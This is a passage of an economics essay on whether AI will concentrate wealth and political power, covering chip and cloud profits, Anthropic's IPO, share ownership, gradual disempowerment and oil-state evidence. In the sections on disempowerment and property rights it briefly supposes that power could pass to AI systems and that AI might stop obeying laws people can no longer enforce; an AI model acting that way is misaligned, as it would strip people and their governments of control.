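The typical economist therefore expects wealth to become more concentrated whether or not AI progress is rapid. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of American wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. The economists also expect ordinary households to get richer, and they expect faster AI progress to help those households. The study's AI experts are more pessimistic about labor and expect its share to fall to 40 percent if AI progress is rapid.

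Growth of 3.5 percent is hard to reconcile with machines that can do nearly all work cheaply. The economy in Korinek and Suh's model eventually grows five times as fast. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, though they offer it as an illustration rather than a prediction. The surveyed economists said they were cautious mainly because businesses can take decades to make full use of a new technology. The survey defined rapid progress by what AI can do, and told participants that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Many of them may have pictured an economy that still needed workers in 2050.

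The economists are also a small and unusual sample. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference. They were much less certain about the rapid case than about their overall forecasts. Most of their disagreement about 2050 came from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

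The superforecasters expect rapid AI progress to make almost no difference to the concentration of wealth. They forecast that the richest tenth will hold 75.0 percent of wealth in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 74.5 percent in their overall forecast. But they earned their reputation mostly by predicting geopolitical events, which is weak evidence that they can forecast the distribution of wealth 25 years ahead.

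## Who earns the returns on AI chips and models

Wealth could become more concentrated long before machines can do every job if a few companies and their owners keep most of the income from AI. Users pay the companies that develop AI models, those developers rent computing power from cloud companies, and the cloud companies buy chips. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the largest profits have gone to the main seller of AI chips.

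### Profits from chips to users

Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI models. It made a profit of $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023, as the AI boom was starting. Its later accounts show profits of $72.9 billion for the year to January 2025 and $120.1 billion for the following year. In the three months to October 25, 2026 alone, it reported a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. About 93 percent of that revenue came from the data center business, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

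The table compares businesses along the chain in roughly the same quarter. Operating profit is profit before interest and tax. The figures for the cloud businesses and Meta come from Wang (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on five technology companies' results. The figures for Anthropic come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

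| Business | What it sells | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | $67 |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | $39 |
| Google Cloud | Cloud computing and some chips | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | $36 |
| Anthropic | AI models | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3 |
| Meta | Advertising, which it targets with AI | $64.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $20 |

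The cloud businesses also host ordinary websites and software, so only part of their profit comes from AI. Meta's figure would be $35 per $100 without $9.9 billion in legal costs.

So far, much of what users pay Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has gone to its suppliers. Its revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, but computing costs erased its profit, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, then bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts. It has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at its latest rate.

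Users' gains are harder to measure. Much of the benefit to consumers never appears in any accounts, and companies seldom report how much AI adds to their profits. In the second quarter of 2026, the profits of American companies outside finance reached 15.2 percent of the value they added, near the highest share since the Second World War. But *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley attributes the increase to higher prices rather than to productivity gains from AI.

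### High spending and high returns

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. This spending shows how much the companies expect to earn from AI, but not whether they are earning it.

By Wang's figures, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in. Free cash flow, which is cash from the business minus that spending, was −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and $18.6 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft's would have been lower if outside suppliers had delivered data center capacity on time.

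Alphabet had negative free cash flow in a quarter when it reported a profit of $26.2 billion. A company deducts the cost of a server from its profit over the years it expects to use the machine, but its cash falls when it pays the bill. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet spent 121 percent of the cash from its business on buildings and equipment, and sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. It had also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of its own chips.

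Negative cash flow is normal for a fast-growing business, so it doesn't prove that the investment is bad. Reported profits can also mislead, because they depend on a guess about how long the chips will stay useful. Suppose a company buys $50 billion of servers that bring in $15 billion a year after running costs. They would bring in $75 billion over five years, but if better chips make them worthless after three, they bring in only $45 billion and the company loses money. If it had assumed a five-year life, its accounts would still have shown a profit of $5 billion in each of the first two years.

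The ratings agency S&P expects six of the largest data center builders to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and thinks it may not recover until 2029. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, points out that the boom therefore depends on investors continuing to finance it.

Nvidia's profits depend on this too, because they come largely from other companies' investment. Investors seem to doubt that such profits will last. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia would earn $261 billion a year. Its market value was about $3.6 trillion in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is only about 14 times its annual profit at that rate, and investors usually pay a much higher multiple for a company whose profits have doubled in a year.

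### What could compete the profits away

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2 percent of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. He estimated that innovators captured about 7 percent at first, then lost about 20 percent of their extra profits each year as competitors caught up.

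Nvidia's profits of $261 billion a year look high by this standard. If they were 7 percent of the value its chips create, that value would be $3.7 trillion a year, more than a tenth of American output. AI is probably not creating that much yet. Either the chips' buyers expect far larger benefits later, or they are paying too much, or Nvidia is keeping an unusually large share.

Large profits attract competitors. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, which gives its customers a strong reason to design their own chips. Google designs its own and now sells them to other companies, and these sales account for part of Google Cloud's growth. But this competition has not yet reduced Nvidia's gross margin, which rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent in a year.

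Prices for AI services seem to be falling. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, spending by the largest corporate customers rose nearly sevenfold in a year, while the number of tokens (small pieces of text) the service processed rose nearly 17-fold. If other customers' spending grew at a similar rate, the average price per token fell by more than half. Some of that drop may reflect customers choosing smaller models rather than price cuts on the same models.

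Model developers face another problem, because anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it at almost no cost. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, explain that competition pushes the price of anything so easy to copy toward zero. A developer can earn a return only by restricting access, for example by keeping the model on its own computers. Even then, rivals may train their own models on the model's answers.

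Open-weight models make it harder for developers to charge for access to closed ones. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models. Once an open-weight model can do a job well enough, any company with suitable computers can offer it, and competition should push the price down to roughly the cost of running it. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on a model, and an equally good open-weight model appears six months after its release. The developer has to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to recover the money before then. With a 12-month lead, it would need $500 million a month. In either case, it then has to pay for the next model, which may need to be more expensive.

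Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models would spread the gains widely. The best closed models may stay ahead, and a free model is of little use to someone who cannot afford the computers to run it at scale. If open-weight models made AI software nearly free, the profits might move to the owners of chips and data centers.

Competition also removes innovators' extra profits but not the ordinary return on capital. In the models of full automation, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent even though no company has any market power. Nordhaus's 2 percent is evidence about innovators' extra profits in an economy that needed workers, so it does not show how much the owners of machines would receive if machines replaced those workers.

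AI developers could make enormous fortunes even if they kept only a small share of the value AI creates. If AI added $20 trillion of value a year and its developers kept 2 percent, they would share $400 billion a year, more than Nvidia earns now.

### What could preserve them

The largest developers can spread the cost of training a model over more customers. If two companies each spend $10 billion on training, the one with 100 million customers needs to recover $100 from each, while the one with 10 million needs $1,000. A large company can also use one model in many products. In his speech, Barr cites a 2025 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that AI's need for data, computing power and better models creates such advantages of scale.

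The shortage of chips strengthens these advantages. Wang notes that companies with steady cash flow, good credit and long-term customers can borrow cheaply and reserve chips, electricity and data centers years ahead. A new company may have to pay more for whatever is left. Anthropic's $5 billion bill for short-term computing suggests how expensive it can be for a company to need more than it reserved.

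Unlike railways and oil wells, AI can also help improve itself. Barr thinks this could give the leading companies an unprecedented advantage. Its size depends on whether rivals get the same help from AI.

Suppose a rival is six months behind, and the leader's newest model doubles the speed of the leader's research. If the rival gets no such help, after a year it is behind by what used to be 18 months of work. If it builds an equally good model six months after the leader did, its research speeds up too, and it stays six months behind. But six months of research now produces twice as much progress, so the leader's product is further ahead than before. If the leader sells its best model, the rival can use it immediately, so this advantage is greatest for a company that keeps its best model to itself and gives up some sales.

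In the figures for late 2026, falling prices, Google's chip sales and Anthropic's loss suggest real competition, but Nvidia's margin shows that one company can still earn very high profits from a scarce input.

### Who owns the companies

Whichever companies in the chain earn the profits, their shareholders own them. According to Morgan Stanley, the fifth of American households with the highest incomes holds 87 percent of the stocks and mutual funds that households own directly.

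| American households | Wealth in stocks and funds | Yearly labor income | Gain if stocks rise 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by income | $49.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion | 60% of a year's labor income |
| Bottom two-fifths by income | $1.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 9% of a year's labor income |

Morgan Stanley calculates that a household in the top fifth needs its portfolio to rise by only 4 percent to offset a 1 percent fall in labor income. For the average household in that group, a 4 percent gain equals about 24 percent of a year's pay, enough to replace 1 percent of pay for 24 years. Many of the professionals whose jobs AI might threaten are therefore partly protected because they own shares in the companies that profit from it. Poorer households lack this protection. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock, according to Trammell, who puts the Gini coefficient for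 ownership of publicly traded stock well above 0.9.

Ordinary savers find it even harder to own shares in companies that have not yet listed on a stock exchange. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily judge and that would lose value if the company explained it publicly. Large investors can pay experts to inspect the company privately, so they will pay more for its shares than small investors, who can't.

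Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 shows how small investors can miss the gains made before a company goes public. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other awards covering 1.1 billion shares (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). The company sold shares to new investors at $83, and the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. A venture fund's private investment of $435 million had grown 16-fold, to about $7 billion. Someone who bought at the opening price lost 13 percent by the end of the day.

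Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). But it offered only 980 million of roughly 18 billion shares, so small investors could have bought at most about 1 percent of the company. More people will own a little of it through index funds in their retirement plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*), but at a price that already reflects high hopes. At the close, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

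Owning shares may also bring little control. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single share with no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the directors. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. If millions of people bought such shares, AI profits would be less concentrated, but a few people would still make the decisions about the technology.

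### Why larger fortunes can earn more

If everyone earned the same return, AI profits would enrich shareholders in proportion to what they already owned. But larger fortunes may earn higher returns. Piketty's best-known evidence for this comes from American universities' endowments between 1980 and 2010. After inflation, endowments below $100 million earned about 6.2 percent a year, while those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 percent. Over 30 years, $1 grows to $6 at the lower rate and to $18 at the higher one.

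Fixed costs are part of the explanation. A team of analysts that costs $1 million a year would use 10 percent of a $10 million fortune but only 0.01 percent of a $10 billion one. Large investors also invest in private companies early. However, universities are not families, and they may have taken more risk or had good luck, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the difference is between rich and ordinary households.

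Trammell thinks AI could narrow or widen this difference. It might do the analysts' work for almost nothing, make private companies easier to value, or help small savers pool their money. But if technology that outsiders can't judge becomes an even larger part of companies' value, more companies may stay private. And if a few people owned nearly all wealth, a company would have little reason to go public, because everyone else would have little to invest.

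### Narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

AI might reduce inequality in pay while increasing inequality in wealth. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) studied this in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, using a model of the British economy and a survey of 28,588 British employees. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in jobs where AI could do many of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. The best-paid workers also owned the most wealth and held more of it in high-return assets, such as company shares.

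In the model, AI takes over some tasks of well-paid workers, which lowers their wages. It also raises productivity, which increases the wages of low-paid workers. But it raises the return on capital too. The table shows how much AI and earlier automation of routine work each change the Gini coefficients, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Inequality of wages | Inequality of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.7 | +7.2 |
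| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.1 | +6.9 |

Wages may not become more equal if AI mostly helps professionals instead of replacing them. When Rockall and colleagues allowed for this, wages became only slightly more equal, if at all, but wealth still became much more unequal. In a version of their model where companies choose how much AI to adopt, the savings from replacing expensive workers led companies to adopt more, which made wealth even more unequal. In that version, a 15 percent tax on capital reduced the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but lowered output by 27 percent, because companies adopted less AI. The size of that loss depends heavily on how the model represents companies' adoption decisions.

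The main comparison assumes that AI affects jobs that make up 30 percent of all hours worked, the same share as earlier automation. If AI can do far more, these figures are a poor guide to the size of its effects. The survey data also leave out entrepreneurs and the self-employed, so they don't include the fortunes of people who found AI companies.

The IMF model builds on *Uneven Growth* (2022), in which Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation increases inequality by raising the return on wealth. When machines can do more tasks, companies want more capital. In many standard models, people then save until the return falls back to its old level. In *Uneven Growth*, they save too little for that, so the return stays higher and people who already own capital grow richer relative to everyone else. Part of the gain from automation goes to owners as higher returns,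 so wages may stagnate even while output grows. The three economists conclude that automation explains part of the rise in American inequality since 1980.

A simple calculation shows why a lasting change in returns matters so much. Suppose fortunes grow at a rate g relative to the economy. Each year, every fortune also has a chance p of being lost or broken up, and a new one of ordinary size takes its place. In the long run,

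share of fortunes that are more than x times their starting size = x raised to the power −p/g

With p at 4 percent and g at 2 percent, 1 in 100 fortunes is more than ten times its starting size. If higher returns raise g to 3 percent, nearly 5 in 100 are. Once g is as high as p, average wealth in the group never stops growing relative to the economy. Only the ratio between p and g affects the result in this calculation, so returns and the breaking up of fortunes matter equally.

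### How many AI fortunes are new

Kuznets expected new industries to make old fortunes less important, and Anthropic's history partly supports this. The company is five years old, and its seven founders each have more than $20 billion. Cameron cites an estimate that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million each. Many of them earned their shares by working, which is how people without capital can still become rich.

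But most of the largest companies in the AI boom are much older. The six on S&P's list of the biggest data center builders are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Meta, the youngest, was founded in 2004, and Nvidia in 1993. The eight people with the best-known fortunes tied to these seven companies were all billionaires before ChatGPT appeared: Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Jeff Bezos, Steve Ballmer, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang.

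On this rough count, which leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, seven large AI fortunes are new and eight belong to people who were already rich from earlier technology. The older fortunes tend to be larger. Huang owned about 3.5 percent of Nvidia in 2025, a stake that would be worth about $125 billion at Nvidia's November 2026 market value.

The founders of these companies made their money themselves, so new industries have raised new families above those who got rich from oil or railways. AI has not displaced the previous generation of technology owners in the same way. Their companies already had the data centers, customers and profits that AI required. They could also buy into their challengers, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and as Amazon and Google did with Anthropic. Kuznets's argument relied on heirs being slow to move their money, but these founders still run or influence their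 companies and moved quickly.

Anthropic's seven founders have joined earlier technology billionaires at the top of the wealth distribution rather than replacing them, so their rise has not made wealth less concentrated.

### If machines were the entrepreneurs

New companies limit the power of existing wealth because investors have to leave a share of the returns to early employees and to founders who have good ideas but little money. Trammell argues that this would end if AI could find the opportunity, design the product and run the company. The AI would be capital, so its owner would receive the founder's share as well as the investor's.

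Wages also spread wealth between generations. Young people save from their wages and gradually buy capital, while older people sell theirs to pay for retirement. Trammell expects that if work no longer paid enough to save from, children's eventual wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and what share they passed on, and talent and education would make little difference. Someone who spent an inheritance could not earn it back, and neither could their children.

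This would make heirs' spending the main way left for a large fortune to shrink, apart from taxes and disasters. Rich families would then have a stronger reason to use trusts, which hold wealth for descendants without letting them spend it freely. In the calculation above, wider use of trusts lowers p, the chance that a fortune breaks up. With g at 2 percent, reducing p from 4 to 3 percent would raise the share of fortunes that are more than ten times their starting size from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 100.

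Charitable foundations might grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, which limits their growth when returns are modest. If full automation raised returns to 30 percent, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by about 25 percent a year.

Trammell's argument depends on machines being able to replace entrepreneurs as well as employees, and on laws that let families keep control of wealth for generations. Anthropic's founders and early employees have become very rich, which is evidence that AI companies in 2026 still need people. Legislatures can also change those laws by limiting how long trusts last or taxing what they hold.

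## Whether concentrated wealth becomes lasting political power

A legislature will tax AI fortunes or limit family trusts only if enough people can force it to. In the past, people could apply pressure by threatening revolt, going on strike or refusing to fight. If machines did the work and the fighting, ordinary people might lose this leverage just as wealth became most concentrated.

### How automation could remove people's leverage

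Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people for two reasons. People vote and protest, and the state needs them to pay most of its taxes, staff its offices and fill its army. The second reason is easy to overlook because states have always needed their people. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

Automation could weaken taxpayers' influence over their government. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60 percent of a government's revenue, and half of all workers go on strike. The government loses 30 percent of its revenue. If taxes on wages supply only 4 percent because machines do most of the work, the same strike reduces revenue by 2 percent, and the factories keep running. The government also has less reason to pay for schools and clinics, because having more educated and healthy people no longer raises much more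 tax.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police restrain a government because they can disobey and because it cannot treat their families too badly. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew. In the earlier example based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a 7 percent chance that troops would fail was enough to make the elite prefer democracy. If machines cut that chance to 1 percent, force would be worth about 40 percent more to the elite than democracy.

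The elite might also have more to lose from democracy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's wider theory, factory owners feared democracy less than landowners did. Voters can divide an estate more easily than a car plant, and industrialists gained from public schools because they needed educated workers. Owners of an automated economy would gain nothing from such schools. Voters who lived on government payments might also demand much more of the owners' income, especially if nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working.

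Concentrated wealth could become lasting political power without anyone planning it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies replace workers because their competitors do, and states automate their armies and offices to keep up with rival states. Companies then spend some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion. People might keep voting, but elections would decide less and less as officials relied on AI for advice and for drafting and enforcing laws. Power could also pass to the AI systems rather than to their owners.

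### From lost leverage to lost votes

The argument has four steps:

1. Machines replace most people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. People can then no longer put pressure on governments or owners by withholding work, taxes or obedience.
3. Owners and rulers have less reason to accept democracy and more reason to oppose it.
4. They end democracy, or leave elections in place but make them meaningless.

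The last step of the argument is the weakest, because owners might have a reason to end democracy but be unable to do it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of reform explains why an elite that already holds power might share it. But in a democracy, elected governments control the army, the courts and the tax office, and they might control the automated versions too. Owners would have to take that control from them, perhaps while the economy still needed millions of workers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who controls the machines when labor loses its value.

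The long history of dictatorship gives some reason to worry. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about the last 200, roughly the period of industrialization. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of theories about why democracies emerged and lasted, concludes that large-scale automation of labor and possible growth in inequality threaten democracy most. But democracy also spread alongside new ideas, better schooling and the fall of empires. If these supported democracy more than workers' bargaining power did, democracy could outlast the need for human labor.

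### Oil states as a test

Some governments already depend less on their people than others do. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from foreigners, typically by selling oil, and needs few of its people to produce that income. If the argument about automation is right, such countries should be less democratic.

Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Oil and mineral wealth tended to make countries less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Other commodity exports did not have this effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and crop income usually goes to private sellers.

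Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favors, so people demand less say in how they are governed.
- They can spend more on police and internal security.
- Growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes, such as new kinds of work, that tend to produce democracy.

The first explanation is open to doubt. It assumes that taxes make people demand representation, as historians have argued they did in early modern England and France. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes had produced such demands in the region. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but not campaigns for democracy.

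In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to hinder democracy. They argued that comparing oil states with other countries is misleading, because lasting differences between countries could explain both their dependence on oil and their lack of democracy. So they followed each country over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that only eight might have suffered politically.

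Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced even $100 of oil per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person are counted as producers, other countries were five times as likely to become democratic.

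They also object to the way Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries. Most of these had become somewhat more democratic, but so had the rest of the world. Suppose oil states gain 2 points on a democracy scale while similar countries without oil gain 6. Oil may have reduced their gain by 4 points. This objection is convincing, and Andersen and Ross found the effect in the period after 1980 even when they allowed for lasting differences between countries.

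They attribute the change to governments beginning to collect the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, almost every oil exporter in the developing world nationalized its industry, and government revenues soared. The effect also seems to reverse when production declines. Fifteen years after a country's oil production peaked, its democracy score was on average about nine percentage points above its earlier trend.

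Norway shows that democracy can survive oil wealth. About 30 percent of the government's revenue comes from oil, and the country's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But long before it found oil, Norway had honest officials, working courts and a democracy that had been stable since 1905. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had an oil shock with mixtures of similar countries that had none. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but it did no harm where democracy was already strong.

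Autocrats also sometimes share oil money. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor in the 1970s and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much to share based on the threats they face. If automated security removed those threats, an autocrat would have less reason to share. Even in Oman, citizens gained better health care but not the power to choose their ruler.

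The oil evidence supports the claim that rulers who do not need their people's taxes can stay in power longer, but not that established democracies collapse when they need those taxes less. However, even oil-rich Norway still needs its citizens to work in its other industries, public services and army. No democracy has yet been tested by an economy that can run without its people's work.

The results also raise a problem for redistribution. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. If a government taxed those profits heavily and paid the money to everyone, it would come to depend on AI for revenue instead of on its people. Norway's experience suggests such a policy is much safer if voters have firm control of the government before the money arrives.

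### Whether people could keep another kind of power

Trammell and Patel accept that democracy might not survive full automation by default, but they think people could preserve it. In their view, power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI might spread that destructive ability widely, such as by making biological weapons easier to create. They don't want people to threaten the world with viruses, but they suggest that society could design a system in which many people had enough power to demand a say in its laws, though not enough to ruin society.

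They compare political power to physical fitness. Physical work used to keep people fit, and when it disappeared, many people became obese. The remedy was to go to the gym rather than return to farm work. Likewise, if the economy no longer gave people political power, a society could maintain that power on purpose.

The comparison leaves out that a ruling group could gain a great deal by keeping other people out of politics, whereas nobody gains much by keeping others out of the gym. The power to disrupt is also hard to share safely, because a capability that lets a million people defend their rights may let one of them commit mass murder. That risk would give a government a good excuse to take the power away. Jan Kulveit has replied that people's share of useful force would shrink toward zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working. The suggestion that institutions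 can be maintained deliberately is more persuasive, but people would have to set them up while they still had the leverage to insist on them.

The information people produce might give them some leverage in the meantime. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organizations to bargain with AI companies over the use of what they write and record. A single writer who refuses loses a small fee and has little effect on the company, but if most of a profession refused together, the company might have to pay or accept conditions on how it used the material. Vincent and colleagues prefer this to relying on regulation alone, partly because AI companies have much political influence.

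Like a union, producers who withhold new work from AI companies can bargain only while the companies need it. AI that could do research and report events by itself would need much less material from people. Producers would also need courts to stop companies from copying their work without permission, since companies have already trained models on pirated work.

### Whether property rights would survive

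All these arguments assume that people would still own the machines. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this implausible. He sees no reason to expect human owners to stay in control if AI systems could do everything better than people, including investing and fighting. If the law let AI systems own property, they would earn the best returns and eventually hold nearly everything. If the law barred them from owning property, they might stop obeying laws that people could no longer enforce.

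The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI obeying the property laws of 2025. Thompson thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If people kept control and AI made everyone rich, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

Mowshowitz thinks the distribution of wealth among people is the wrong thing to worry about. He would happily let other people own galaxies if everyone were safe and had a thousand times as much as today. In so rich an economy, a tiny tax would be enough to support everyone. But people with no leverage would be living on charity, whether from a government or private donors, and he concedes that people have good reason to be wary of inequality because it leads to power.

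The objection is strongest against predictions about the distant future. It is hard to see why a share certificate from 2026 should still entitle someone's heirs to a fortune in a world run by machines far more capable than any person. The objection is much weaker for the next few years, while people still run working courts, tax offices and company boards. Wealth can influence who controls AI during that period, so inequality among people may affect whether humanity stays in control.

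Insecure property rights could also make fortunes less permanent. An owner who depends on the state to protect a data center can lose it to the state. Such a seizure would make both wealth and power less concentrated if an elected government took the property and spread the income widely, but it would not be a correction if a dictator took it and another small group ended up in control.

### Money in American politics

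Rich people can influence a government without automated armies. The best-known evidence that they already dominate American policy is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and Page checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They compared the wishes of middle-income people, people near the 90th percentile of income, and organized interest groups.

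The wishes of people in the middle made almost no difference once the other two groups were taken into account. The government adopted about 18 percent of proposals that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported.

Critics point out that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien used the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent, a difference of about 11 policies in two decades. Omar Bashir's (2015) simulations suggest that Gilens and Page's method could find almost no influence for average citizens even if they had a good deal of it.

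Gilens and Page acknowledged that ordinary people often get what they want, but argued that this may happen only because affluent people want it too. If AI leads the two groups to want different things, for instance on taxing capital, ordinary people could no longer rely on that agreement to get what they want. However, the figures do not show that the affluent would usually win such disputes.

The data also provide little information about billionaires. People at the 90th percentile include many doctors and managers, and surveys reach too few of the very rich to measure their views separately. The data end before 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they acted independently of the candidates.

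AI companies and their investors have used that freedom. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards. These sums are large for a congressional race but small for an industry in which Nvidia, at its latest rate of profit, earns $100 million in a little over three hours.

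How often a committee's candidates win is a poor measure of its influence. A committee that supports only favorites will win most of its races without changing anything, while one that loses may still deter other politicians from opposing it. The AI donors also disagree about regulation, which makes it harder for the industry to get its way on that issue. They might unite more easily against a heavy tax on their profits.

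Paul Graham, a startup investor quoted by Mowshowitz, lists three ways the rich might turn money into political power: tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying news media. Graham used to say that technology billionaires did none of these things. He now says he has seen all three under the current administration, though he thinks most of these billionaires still just want to work on their products.

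### Voters, data centers and government orders

Public opinion has moved against the industry despite its money. Lichtenberg reports a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area. In a Politico poll in July, only 16 percent thought data centers benefited both their area and the country. The share who believed data centers raise electricity bills had grown from 43 percent in January to nearly 60 percent.

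This opposition has had results. Local campaigns blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. In July New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. Democrats campaigning in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had begun attacking data centers in their advertising by August, while some Republicans were retreating, without much publicity, from policies they once promoted.

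Residents' power to block data centers could outlast their jobs, because a data center needs land, electricity and permits even if it doesn't need their labor. But a company that meets resistance in one state can build in another, and Trammell suggests that automated factories might one day operate in international waters or outer space. Blocking construction may also help companies that already own data centers, since computing power sells for more when it is scarce.

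Much of the anger concerns electricity bills rather than the ownership of AI, though that could change. Lichtenberg also cites a Public Citizen finding that nearly three-quarters of Americans want the government to act on job losses caused by AI. Self-correction through politics would require this kind of demand, but a general wish for action falls well short of agreement on a particular law.

Governments can also give AI companies direct orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026. In a survey that closed just before the order, the typical AI expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The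 June order did not count as such a restriction because the models were already on the market.

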